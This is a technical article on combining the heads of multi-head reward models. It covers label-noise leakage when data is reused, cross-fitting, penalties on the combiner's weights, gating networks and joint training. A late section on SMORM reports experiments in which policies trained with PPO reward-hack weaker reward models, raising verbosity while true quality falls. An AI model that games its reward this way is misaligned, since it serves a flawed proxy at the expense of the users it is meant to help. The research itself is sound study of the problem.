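| Dataset | Original network | Last layer retrained on reused data | Last layer retrained on held-out data | Reused data, but smallest groups new to the backbone |
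|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 80.7% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 58.0% | 70.1% | 66.5% |

Held-out data gave better results than the training data on all four datasets, by 2.7 to 12.1 points. The smallest group in MultiNLI has 1,521 examples in the training data and only 613 in the held-out data, so a larger balanced set doesn't explain the result on that dataset.

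The last column shows a control in which the researchers removed the smallest groups before training the backbone, then put them back to train the last layer. Without retraining the last layer, the CivilComments network reached 8.4% accuracy on its worst group. Training a new last layer on this weaker backbone raised that to 66.5%, compared with 58.0% when the backbone had trained on the same examples as the last layer. CelebA improved by 8.3 points and MultiNLI by 1.5, while Waterbirds showed no clear difference.

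Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the gap to a shift in the features. Once a backbone has trained on an example, its features for that example no longer resemble its features for similar new examples. They plotted the Waterbirds features and found this shift in the small groups only when the backbone had trained on those examples.

Average accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the version with reused data had the higher average on three of the four datasets, including by 4.8 points on CivilComments. A reward model could likewise do well on a broad benchmark while its combiner weights its heads wrongly on rare kinds of prompt.

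In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) dispute earlier explanations of why retraining the last layer works. They varied the balance between groups in both stages while keeping the amount of data constant. Held-out retraining beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They had expected it to help because training squeezes together the features of each class in the training data but not in held-out data. But even after more than three times the usual amount of training, they found little of this collapse, and its measured values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

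Their result explains most of the improvement over the original networks but less of the gap between reused and held-out data, because Kirichenko and colleagues balanced both sets. A factor of ten is also large enough to allow a shift that matters to a combiner. On Waterbirds, though, the held-out images come from a somewhat different distribution than the training images, which may account for some of the 2.7 points.

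The gaps could be smaller in a reward model, because ArmoRM's backbone trained for only one pass over its data, while the image networks trained for 50 to 100 and the text networks for five. The labels in these datasets are also mostly correct, so the experiments mainly test whether features differ on examples the network was trained on, and provide less evidence about how much label noise gets through.

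### How many passes a reward model tolerates

Developers disagree about how many times a fully fine-tuned reward model can see the same data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's reward model quickly overfitted when trained for multiple passes, even though changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on the second pass. Cohere therefore used each example once, starting with about 4 million lower-quality examples and finishing with about 350,000 high-quality ones.

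Other teams did not have this problem. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports five passes over the training data without a significant drop in accuracy on new pairs. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight of the 18 best newly trained reward models were trained for two passes, and the second pass did not inherently harm the policies trained with them.

All of these results concern performance on new responses. A combiner also needs the scores on old responses to be free of label noise, and a model can do well on new responses while reproducing the noise on old ones. *Reason to Rote* (2025) shows this in arithmetic, with training data that included wrong answers such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, and gave the correct answer, 5485, even for the mislabelled sums. With further training they memorized the wrong answers, and by the end they reproduced nearly all of them while being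 nearly perfect on new sums.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models can also tolerate a lot of label noise. After five passes over HelpSteer2 with half the labels replaced by random ones, accuracy on RewardBench was 75.7%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. But RewardBench accuracy doesn't measure how many of the random labels the model memorized, which is what would matter for a combiner trained on the same pairs.

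Stopping training early helps in some cases. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained small networks on data with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. Accuracy on new examples peaked between passes 3 and 6 through the data, when the networks had memorized at most about 3% of the wrong labels. Memorization began around pass 10 and reached 96% to 98% by pass 200. But the measure counts only labels that a network reproduces outright, so it would miss a head that moves a score a tenth of the way towards a wrong rating, and a combiner could still use that difference.

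A reward model can become better on its training pairs than on new ones after a single pass over the data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) trained reward models on two preference datasets, and one pass gave the best accuracy on new pairs, 65% and 72%. The training loss dropped sharply when the second pass began, even though the models had trained on each pair only once before. Training for one pass is a sensible way to protect accuracy, but it doesn't make the scores on those pairs safe to reuse for training the combiner.

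### When theory allows reuse

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate the effect of a treatment, such as how a training course affects wages. A first-stage model predicts wages from age, education and other background facts, and a second stage uses these predictions to estimate the effect. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) showed that an overfitted first stage can bias the estimate so much that it no longer improves at the normal rate as data accumulate. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017) warns that analysts may not notice the problem.

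The remedy combines cross-fitting with Neyman orthogonality. Cross-fitting is the economists' name for using out-of-fold predictions and rotating the folds. Neyman orthogonality means designing the second stage so that small errors in the first-stage predictions barely affect the estimate. Both seem to matter, since *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) found that cross-fitting without orthogonality helped relatively little in its examples.

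A combiner isn't orthogonal, but this matters less than it would in economics because the goals differ. Economists want the estimate that perfect first-stage predictions would give, while a developer wants the best weights for imperfect heads, and a head that makes larger errors should get less weight. The theory's reason for cross-fitting, to keep the heads' errors independent of the noise in the combiner's labels, still applies.

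Older proofs allowed reuse if the first-stage model came from a sufficiently simple family, a requirement known as the Donsker condition. *Machine learning for causal inference* (2020) notes that it can be difficult or impossible to verify this for a machine learning method. Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, replaced it with a condition on stability. Let $\hat g$ be the first-stage model, $\hat g^{(-i)}$ the same model retrained after swapping example $i$ for a fresh one, and $\nu(Z_i; g)$ what the second stage computes from example $i$. Reuse is safe if

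$$\max_i\; E\,\big|\nu(Z_i;\hat g) - \nu(Z_i;\hat g^{(-i)})\big| = o(n^{-1/2})$$

The theorem requires the effect of any one example on its own result to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, and a matching condition to hold for new examples. It still requires orthogonality and a first stage that becomes accurate quickly enough.

For a least-squares head, the effect of a label on its own prediction is the leverage, about $p/n$. This is smaller than $1/\sqrt n$ only if $p$ is smaller than $\sqrt n$. *Two-Step Estimation and Inference with Possibly Many Included Covariates* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) reaches the same boundary with a different argument, proving that a least-squares first stage with $p$ features can bias the second stage by an amount of order $p/\sqrt n$, measured in standard errors. In a simulation with 80 features and 2,000 examples, where the average leverage was just 0.04,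 a 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 76% of the time.

ArmoRM's heads are far outside this boundary. Even the UltraFeedback heads, which have 240,000 ratings, use 4,096 features, more than eight times the square root of 240,000 (about 490). A head with that many features would need well over 16.8 million ratings.

With 240,000 examples, the random error in a weight is on the order of 0.002. A bias of order 0.02 is much larger than that, so a confidence interval around the weight would be badly wrong. The reward itself would hardly change, though, and the reward is what matters for ranking responses. The bias is therefore consistent with the finding that a leverage of 0.02 does almost no harm.

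Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern tested their condition with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a label by copying the label of the most similar training example. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the model reproduces every training label exactly. Reusing the data gave a bias of 0.5, whether they used 50 examples or 1,000. Cross-fitting kept the bias at or below 0.02.

Another experiment used an average of many nearest-neighbour models, each trained on a small random part of the data. With 1,000 examples and about 30 in each part, reusing the data for both stages gave a bias of 0.003, and cross-fitting gave 0.002. Reuse had slightly less random error because its first stage trained on all the data. Such averaging can make any model stable, but the theorem requires each part to be much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, that means far fewer than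 253 prompts per model, which is too few to train a useful head.

One simulation result should not be applied to reward models. When each part contained about half of the 1,000 examples, every label made up roughly half of its own prediction, yet the bias was only 0.001. The second stage in that experiment subtracts the predictions from the outcome and the treatment, then compares the remainders. Reusing the data shrinks both remainders by the same proportion, so the effect cancels. It does not cancel in a combiner, and in the earlier two-head example an absorption of one half gave weights of −1 and 2.

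A linear head on a clean backbone meets the stability condition once $n$ is large enough, because its number of features stays fixed and its leverage falls in proportion to $1/n$. A developer can also check this by computing the leverages. A fine-tuned backbone offers neither assurance, and it has far more parameters than training examples, so it doesn't meet the simplicity condition either. Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern note that earlier work established stability for some models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods used to train language models. But those proofs rely on assumptions about the loss and the step sizes that may not hold when fine-tuning a large network, and the sudden drop in loss at the start of a second pass suggests that individual examples do affect the trained model.

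### Four setups from safest to least safe

| Setup | Own-label noise in the scores | Using the same data for both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judges that never trained on the labels | None | Safe |
| Linear heads on a clean backbone | About $p/n$ | Safe at about 0.02, doubtful at 0.1, unsafe above 0.25 |
| Linear heads on a backbone tuned on the combiner's labels | $p/n$ plus an unknown amount from the features | Risky at any leverage |
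| Fully fine-tuned heads | Unknown, and possibly nearly all of it | Unsafe |

The thresholds for linear heads are judgements based on the two-head example. A developer rarely needs to rely on them, because leave-one-out scores for such heads take almost no compute to calculate.

Prompted judges are the safest option only if they haven't seen the labels before. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer are public, so a commercial model may have seen them during training. Prompted judges can be almost as accurate as trained reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 as a prompted judge in 2025, compared with 84.1 for the best trained reward model and 76.7 for the 27-billion-parameter Quantile Reward Model.

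The order of the middle two can reverse. Without their penalty and early stopping, the heads of Multi-Head ProbeRM could reproduce every label even on a clean backbone. A backbone tuned for one pass at a low learning rate could easily leak less than those heads.

ArmoRM belongs in the third row, even though its largest heads would be safe on a clean backbone. For systems in the last two rows, the combiner needs either preference labels that no earlier stage has used, as in Quan's 60/40 split, or out-of-fold scores from copies of the whole model, including the backbone.

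## How much freedom should the combiner have?

A weighted sum of a few dozen head scores needs little restraint if the scores are clean and it has thousands of prompts to learn from. A gate needs much more. Out-of-fold scores keep the heads' label noise out of the combiner's inputs, but the combiner's own preference labels are noisy too, and every free parameter helps it fit that noise. When least squares fits $K$ weights to $n$ independent examples with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error on new examples rises by about

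$$\frac{K\sigma^2}{n}$$

With UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts and a noise variance of 1, the increase is 0.0003 for 19 weights and 0.19 for the 12,291 parameters of a single-layer gate. The formula is only a rough guide for a gate.

### Why similar heads get large opposite weights

A small average error can hide weights that are badly wrong. Suppose two helpfulness heads give nearly the same score to most responses. Their weighted sum can be rewritten as

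$$w_A s_A + w_B s_B = (w_A+w_B)\,\frac{s_A+s_B}{2} + (w_A-w_B)\,\frac{s_A-s_B}{2}$$

The last term hardly varies from one response to the next, so the combiner can raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount without changing its predictions much. The data determine the sum of the weights well and the difference between them badly. If both heads have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, the standard error of each weight is

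$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}}$$

With 1,000 prompts and a noise variance of 1, the standard error of each head's weight is 0.03 for uncorrelated heads, 0.17 at a correlation of 0.982 and 0.35 at 0.996. The errors in the two weights go in opposite directions, so at 0.996 two equally good heads could easily get weights of 0.85 and 0.15.

Mohammad and Meherab found correlations this high when they combined 45 models that predict exam scores. Eight of the models were near-duplicates of better ones, with correlations that averaged 0.982 and reached 0.996. Removing these eight cut the condition number, which compares how much the predictions vary in their most and least variable directions, from 847 to 392. A high condition number means unstable weights. The table gives the root mean squared error on exam scores from 0 to 100.

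| Combiner | Models | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1 | 9.247 |
| Plain average | 45 | 8.894 |
| Linear weights, no penalty | 45 | 8.691 |
| Linear weights, ridge penalty | 45 | 8.627 |
| Ridge penalty after removing duplicates and adding summary statistics | 37 | 8.583 |
| The same with a lasso penalty | 37 | 8.584 |

*CORE-STACK+* argues that penalties are not enough, because they shrink the weights but leave the redundant models in place. The exam-score results give this limited support. The ridge penalty alone lowered the error by 0.064, and the further steps lowered it by 0.044. In a separate test of the individual steps, adding summary statistics such as the mean and spread of the predictions helped more than removing duplicates.

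Removing a reward head because it correlates with another can be risky. Two safety heads could agree on 98% of ordinary responses but differ on the rare dangerous ones, where the second head matters most.

### What each restraint prevents

Redundancy was already a familiar problem in the 1990s, when Merz and Pazzani's *Combining Neural Network Regression Estimates with Regularized Linear Weights* proposed penalized weights for sets of neural networks. Most constraints used today limit the signs, sum or size of the weights.

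Non-negative weights prevent one head from cancelling another, as weights of −9 and 10 can. They also rule out useful penalties, so ArmoRM corrects for verbosity before its gate combines the scores.

Requiring the weights to sum to one fixes the scale of the reward, but this alone still allows large weights of opposite sign, such as −9 and 10. If the weights must also be non-negative, the reward stays between the lowest and highest head scores.

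A ridge penalty adds $\lambda\sum_k w_k^2$ to the loss. Weights of −1 and 2 add $5\lambda$, while two weights of 0.5 add only $0.5\lambda$, so the combiner splits weight between similar heads unless one of them fits the data much better. A lasso penalty adds $\lambda\sum_k |w_k|$, which sets some weights to exactly zero and tends to keep one head from a group of near-duplicates. In the exam-score experiment, lasso removed 68% of the inputs with almost no change in error. A third penalty, $\lambda\sum_k (w_k - 1/K)^2$, pulls the weights toward a plain average.

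Early stopping has a similar effect if training starts from equal weights. Gradient descent quickly adjusts the weights along the directions in which the head scores vary most, but is slow to separate the weights of heads with similar scores. Stopping early therefore leaves those heads with nearly equal weights.

Developers can combine restraints. *Remote Sensing-Based Hybrid Statistical and Machine Learning Ensemble Modeling of Yellowfin Tuna* (2026), which combines five models of fish catches, uses non-negative weights with a ridge penalty:

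$$\min_{w_0,\; w_k \ge 0}\; \sum_i \Big(y_i - w_0 - \sum_k w_k z_{ik}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k w_k^2$$

Here $z_{ik}$ is model $k$'s out-of-fold prediction for example $i$. The weights can have any sum because the constant $w_0$ corrects the overall level. That constant cancels in a preference pair, and the combiner needs an adjustable scale instead. If head scores run from 0 to 1 and non-negative weights sum to one, two rewards can differ by at most 1, which limits the preference probability to about 0.73. ArmoRM's adjustable scale $\beta$ removes that limit but also lets the model become overconfident again, so a developer should check the scale on held-out pairs.

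Forcing the combiner's weights to sum to one can also reduce accuracy. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* found this in theory and in simulations, because a sum slightly below one shrinks the predictions, which helps when labels are noisy. *View selection in multi-view stacking* (2020) compared several non-negative combiners on simulated data with up to 300 groups of features and one model per group. Lasso and elastic net, which mixes the lasso and ridge penalties, had very similar accuracy. Ridge and the sum-to-one combiner did noticeably worse when the groups were uncorrelated, so the best constraint depends on the set of heads.

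### Breiman's regressions and Ting and Witten's classifiers

The best-known experiments disagree about whether non-negative weights are necessary. In 1996 Breiman stacked regression models in two ways. In one, he pruned a large decision tree step by step to get a long series of trees, each slightly different from the next. In the other, he started with a linear regression on all the variables and removed them one at a time. He fitted the weights by least squares on cross-validated predictions. According to *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, unconstrained weights still often overfitted, so Breiman first tried a ridge constraint and then settled on non-negative weights, which seemed to work best. He didn't require the weights to sum to one because it made little difference.

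Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, describe Breiman's constraint as crucial for guaranteeing that stacking is more accurate than the best single regression model. They then tested it on classification. Their first stage used three very different methods: a decision tree, naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour model. Each produced class probabilities for held-out examples in ten-fold cross-validation. The main combiner fitted a separate linear regression for each class and chose the class with the highest output. The table shows the percentage of test examples that each approach misclassified on two artificial and eight real datasets.

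| Dataset | Examples | Best single model | Linear, unconstrained | Linear, non-negative | Decision tree as combiner | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led24 | 200 | 32.8 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 41.7 | 31.8 |
| Waveform | 300 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Horse | 368 | 17.1 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| Credit | 690 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| Vowel | 990 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
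| Euthyroid | 3,163 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Splice | 3,177 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 40.1 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 39.0 |
| Nettalk | 5,438 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Coding | 20,000 | 25.0 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 22.3 | 23.1 |

Requiring non-negative weights changed the error by at most 0.1 points on nine datasets. On Horse it reduced the error by 0.6 points, but the best single model's standard error there is about 1.6. The weights changed far more than the errors. For one class in Led24, the unconstrained weights on the three models were −0.37, 0.26 and 0.84, and the non-negative ones were 0, 0.19 and 0.64. Ting and Witten still recommend the constraint because it makes the weights easier to interpret.

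The two results probably differ because Breiman combined many nearly identical models, while Ting and Witten combined three unlike ones. Classification also tolerates more error, since an error in the outputs matters only if it changes which class comes first. A reward model's heads are often highly correlated, like Breiman's models, but as in classification, only the order of the outputs matters when ranking two responses. Non-negative weights are therefore a sensible default for heads that all measure something desirable, especially when there are many similar heads.

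Majority vote, which weights every model equally, did about as well as the linear combiner on Horse and Splice, where the three models had comparable accuracy. It did much worse on Vowel, where naive Bayes was wrong 51% of the time and the nearest-neighbour model was wrong 2.6% of the time. Shrinking toward equal weights carries the same risk if one head is much worse than the others.

### Restraints on leaked scores

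In the earlier two-head example, head A measures quality perfectly and head B has fit half of the noise in its training labels. The next table shows what each restraint does when the combiner trains on in-sample scores. The penalties are added to the mean squared error.

| Restraint | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error on new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Sum to one | −1 | 2 | 2.00 |
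| Non-negative | 0 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Non-negative and sum to one | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.21 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0625 |
| None, but out-of-fold scores | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one removes three quarters of the added error, but the combiner still selects the wrong head. With a lasso penalty it selects the same head, and a stronger penalty would not restore head A. Equal weights do best among the restraints because they don't depend on the leaked scores, though they would do badly if head B were useless.

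Sign constraints can also have no effect. In the version of the example where both heads make errors of their own, the in-sample weights are already 0 and 1, and the error is 1.50. Equal weights would lower the error to 1.19, and training the combiner on out-of-fold scores would lower it to 1.14. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* describes a more extreme case, with a series of least-squares models that each have all the previous model's features and some new ones. A combiner trained on their in-sample predictions gives all its weight to the largest model, so its weights are also already non-negative and sum to one.

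Choosing the strength of a penalty requires validation prompts that the heads never trained on. Developers usually try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out rows of the combiner's table. But if the heads trained on those rows, they contain the leak too. In the two-head example, weights of −1 and 2 predict every row perfectly, so this procedure would choose no penalty. Early stopping also needs prompts that the heads never trained on, because otherwise the validation loss would keep falling while the weights got worse.

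One penalty does correct the leak itself. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* charges each least-squares model for its number of features $d_k$ by adding this term to the mean squared error:

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\sum_k w_k d_k$$

The ratio $d_k/n$ is the head's average leverage, the share of label noise it absorbs. This share is 0 for head A and 0.5 for head B, so the penalty is simply $w_B$. Adding it to the training error gives

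$$(1-w_A-w_B)^2 + \Big(1-\frac{w_B}{2}\Big)^2 + w_B = (1-w_A-w_B)^2 + \frac{w_B^2}{4} + 1$$

For weights chosen in advance, the right-hand side equals the error on new responses, and it is smallest at the correct weights of 1 and 0. The paper adds another term for weights fitted to the same data. A developer also needs to know the noise variance and each head's leverage, so leave-one-out scores are easier for linear heads, and the penalty doesn't help with a fine-tuned backbone.

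Constraining the combiner can also increase error when the scores are free of leakage. In the two-head example, fitting the combiner on out-of-fold scores with a ridge penalty of 1 would raise the error from 1.00 to 1.15.

### Is a weighted sum flexible enough?

Ting and Witten's linear combiner matched or beat the best single model on all ten of their datasets, while their decision-tree combiner beat that model on only three. They explain that a linear sum pools the models' confidence directly, while a tree looks for interactions that are undesirable in this task. The trees also sometimes had little data, as on Led24, which has ten classes, so the combiner had 30 inputs and only 200 examples. On Nettalk, a neural network combiner had the same error as the linear one but took 4,790 seconds to train instead of 2.9.

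*Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (2026) found the same pattern when combining six heavily correlated models of road accidents. In one task, a linear combiner had an AUC of 0.658 and a plain average had 0.657, while XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, had only 0.619.

Sprejer and colleagues ran the closest test in reward modelling, combining scores from ten prompted judges. They used 80% of their 2,000 examples for training and the rest for testing. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in the target ratings that each combiner explained.

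| Combiner | Parameters for ten scores | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, rescaled | None fitted | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 2 to 11 | 0.544 |
| Additive model | About 50 to 100 | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 385 to 1,537 | 0.578 |

With 400 test examples, each $R^2$ has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference between the network and the additive model is too small to be meaningful. The gain from linear regression may also have little to do with weighting the judges. Sprejer and colleagues describe the regression as fitted on the judges' average score, or on the best judge's score, which would mainly correct the scale.

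The additive model's curves had 5 to 10 pieces per judge, and in tuning it did best with fewer pieces and a stronger penalty. The network's training stopped early if 15 passes brought no improvement.

Cleaner labels made a much larger difference than a more flexible combiner. Each target rating came from one of 14 simulated people, chosen at random. Averaging all 14 ratings instead raised $R^2$ to 0.695 for the additive model and 0.690 for the network. Part of that rise came from the test ratings, which also became less noisy and so easier to predict. Still, a developer with a limited budget may gain more from a second label on each pair than from a larger combiner.

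Too little freedom can also hurt. When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scores, for example by making them overly generous, the plain average lost up to 40% of its $R^2$, while the learned combiners stayed fairly stable.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM's gate has far more freedom than any of these combiners. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units between 4,096 input features and 19 outputs. The number of connections is

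$$4{,}096 \times 1{,}024 + 2 \times 1{,}024^2 + 1{,}024 \times 19 = 6{,}310{,}912$$

Another 3,091 constants bring the total to about 6.3 million parameters, roughly six per preference pair. Wang and colleagues trained the combiner for 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, or about ten passes over the data.

A gate memorizes a pair by learning which heads happen to rank it correctly. Let $d_k$ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score on head $k$, let $D = \sum_k g_k d_k$ be the difference in reward, and let $p = \sigma(\beta D)$ be the predicted probability of the label. If $o_k$ is the gate's output for head $k$ before the softmax, then

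$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_k} = -\beta\,(1-p)\,g_k\,(d_k - D)$$

Each training step raises the weight of every head that favours the chosen response more strongly than the current mixture does, even when the annotator mistakenly chose the worse response.

In a mislabelled pair, for example, a correctness head might score the chosen response 0.04 lower than the rejected one and a verbosity head might score it 0.02 higher, each with a weight of 0.5. With $\beta = 100$, the loss is 1.31. If the gate moves 90% of the weight to the verbosity head, the loss falls to 0.22. A combiner with fixed weights would have to apply that change to every other pair, which would raise the loss elsewhere. A large gate can confine the change to similar prompts, so the loss on other pairs rises very little.

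All pairs from a prompt share one set of weights, so overfitting is harder on UltraFeedback, which has about five pairs per prompt. When a prompt has only one pair, sharing weights does not limit overfitting.

ArmoRM scored 4.1 points higher on RewardBench with its gate than with fixed weights, so the gate clearly learned something useful. The comparison doesn't show whether a smaller gate, or one trained for fewer passes, would have scored as well or better.

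Dorka trained the Quantile Reward Model's gate for only three passes, with a learning rate of 0.0003 instead of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.001, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The shorter training is probably the more important restraint. The optimizer, AdamW, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the sum of the learning rates over all steps is about eleven times as large for ArmoRM as for Dorka's model. The weight decay has almost no effect because AdamW multiplies it by the learning rate, so it removes less than 0.1% of a parameter's value over the whole run.

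Coscrato, Inácio and Izbicki (2019), in *The NN-Stacking*, built a similar gate with stronger restraints. They used a small neural network to set the weights of six regression models from the input features. They trained it on out-of-fold predictions, stopped when validation error no longer improved, and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the network's units at each training step. On a dataset of 241,600 running times for graphics-card programs, the mean squared error was 30,829 with Breiman's fixed weights, 18,749 with varying weights that sum to one, and 11,336 with unconstrained varying weights.

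Freedom helped in this case, but the network had only about 22,000 parameters for 181,000 training examples. An ordinary neural network that predicted the running times directly had an error of 14,596, less than half that of the fixed weights, so much of the gain may come from the gate learning the task itself rather than from choosing well among the models. A reward model's gate has less opportunity to do this, because its only input is the prompt and information about the responses comes only through the heads.

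The strictest gate selects only one model for each input. *Conditional Super Learner* (Valdes, Interian and colleagues, 2019) alternates between learning which model to use in each region of the input space and refitting each model on its own region. Each step is guaranteed to lower the loss only if the selector learns from the models' errors on their own training data. Valdes and colleagues give up that guarantee and use cross-validated errors because they expect a selector trained on in-sample errors to overfit.

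Developers can also restrict the gate's inputs. The gate in *CORE-STACK+* has fewer than 15,000 parameters, and its only input is the first-stage models' out-of-fold predictions, which contain much less information about an individual example than thousands of backbone features do. *Bridging Models and Modalities* (2026) combines two models of driver behaviour, one based on laboratory data and one on street data, and sets each driver's weights with a logit model that uses only four characteristics, such as driving experience.

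A reward model could use a similarly small gate by sorting prompts into a few types and fitting one set of weights for each. Quan's DMoERM has a router that sorts prompts into five task types. Five sets of 19 weights make 95 parameters, so even a held-out fifth of UltraFeedback would provide about 135 prompts per parameter. A penalty that pulls each set toward the overall weights would limit overfitting for types with few prompts.

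## Does training the heads and the combiner together avoid the problem?

Joint training avoids the usual form of the leak because no second step estimates the heads' accuracy from their in-sample scores. But the whole model can still overfit noisy labels, and only testing on held-out prompts will show this. Joint training can also make individual heads harder to interpret, since a head no longer has to be accurate if another head makes up for its errors.

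### What changes when one optimization fits every part

In joint training, the preference loss changes the heads as well as the combiner. For a weighted sum with loss $L$, the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial R}\, s_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial R}\, w_k$$

If a chosen response's reward is too low, a joint training step can raise a head's weight, its score, or both. Joint training can reach any set of heads and weights that two-stage training can, and it has more parameters to adjust. With enough training, it will fit the preference labels, including their noise, at least as closely as two-stage training does, unless a penalty or another loss prevents this.

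In the earlier two-head example, head A measured quality $s$ perfectly and head B had absorbed half of the label noise $e$. Fitting the weights to in-sample scores gave an error of 2 on new responses, when the lowest possible error was 1. Suppose joint training instead fits the reward $s + wg$, where $g$ is the noise that head B learns and $w$ is the combiner's weight on it. With a penalty of $g^2$ on the head, each training example adds

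$$(e - wg)^2 + g^2$$

If $w$ stays at 1, the minimum is at $g = 0.5e$. The reward absorbs half of the noise and the error on new responses is 1.25, because no second fit doubles the noise. If training can adjust $w$ too, the share of noise in the reward becomes

$$\frac{w^2}{1+w^2}$$

This is 0.8 at $w = 2$ and 0.9 at $w = 3$. As $w$ grows, the training loss keeps falling and the error on new responses climbs towards 2, as it does with the leak. A free combiner weight can therefore undo a penalty on a head, so the developer has to penalize both or stop training early.

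Joint training has an advantage during its first pass through the data. The heads and the combiner have not yet trained on a batch when the model scores it, so the combiner learns from scores that don't yet contain the noise in that batch's labels. In this respect the scores resemble out-of-fold scores. The advantage ends when the second pass begins, and it is weaker if a response appears in several pairs or if the backbone trained on the same labels earlier.

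### SMORM's shared backbone

The most detailed evidence for joint training in reward models comes from SMORM, a model by Zhang and colleagues that has one preference head and several attribute heads on a shared backbone. Its loss is the sum of a Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs and a regression loss on rated responses, and the pairs and ratings can come from different datasets. Both terms train the backbone, but each head has its own term, and the loss contains no combiner.

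For their main test of reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from Skywork80K and the ratings from HelpSteer2. They kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appear in Skywork80K, so the ratings added labels but no new responses. Because of this overlap, the heads and gate of Dorka's 27-billion-parameter Quantile Reward Model probably trained on some of the same responses, even though the heads used one dataset and the gate used the other.

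The reward model and the policy both started from Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 20,000 prompts from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback. They left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, which made reward hacking easier. They also ran best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 other prompts. They judged the results with a gold reward model, a stronger model whose scores stand in for true quality. It had 7 billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

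| Reward model | Gold reward under PPO | Gold reward under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN, with separate heads for quality and length | Fell | Rose slightly |
| GRM, which also trains on generating text | Rose | Fell |
| Separate preference and attribute models, averaged | Rose steadily | Rose, but did worse than a plain preference model |
| SMORM | Rose the most | Rose the most |

SMORM did about equally well with the preference head alone and with an average of the preference and attribute scores. The attribute heads therefore seem to help mainly by improving the backbone's features during training.

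In a second test, the reward model's preference pairs also came from Unified-Feedback. The gold reward rose and then fell when the policy trained against a plain preference model or GRM, but kept rising with SMORM. With a stronger base model, Mistral 7B, and the original Skywork80K pairs, the plain model and GRM showed no clear reward hacking, though SMORM still did better. GPT-4o also compared policies on 500 prompts. When the reward models had trained on 40,000 pairs, it preferred the policy trained with SMORM's preference head 75.7% of the time and the one trained with a plain preference model 23.8% of the time.

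Zhang and colleagues also tracked five attributes of the policy's responses during training. With the plain preference model, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM, all five rose. These scores are weaker evidence than the gold rewards because they came from SMORM's own attribute heads, which share a backbone with the reward that the policy had learned to maximize.

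### What the two theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem aims to explain why the preference head does well alone. Let $r_s$ be its score and $r_m$ the mean of the attribute heads' scores. For every response,

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

A high preference score therefore guarantees some minimum attribute score. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The features have a maximum size.
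- The features of rated responses, and the differences between chosen and rejected responses, vary in every direction.
- On average, the attribute heads together don't score rejected responses above chosen ones.

It also assumes that each head has reached the best weights for an unlimited amount of data. The paper defines $c$ through the features' averages and covariances, but for these best weights it simplifies to

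$$c = \frac{E\big[r_m(x,y_c) - r_m(x,y_r)\big]}{E\big[r_s(x,y_c) - r_s(x,y_r)\big]}$$

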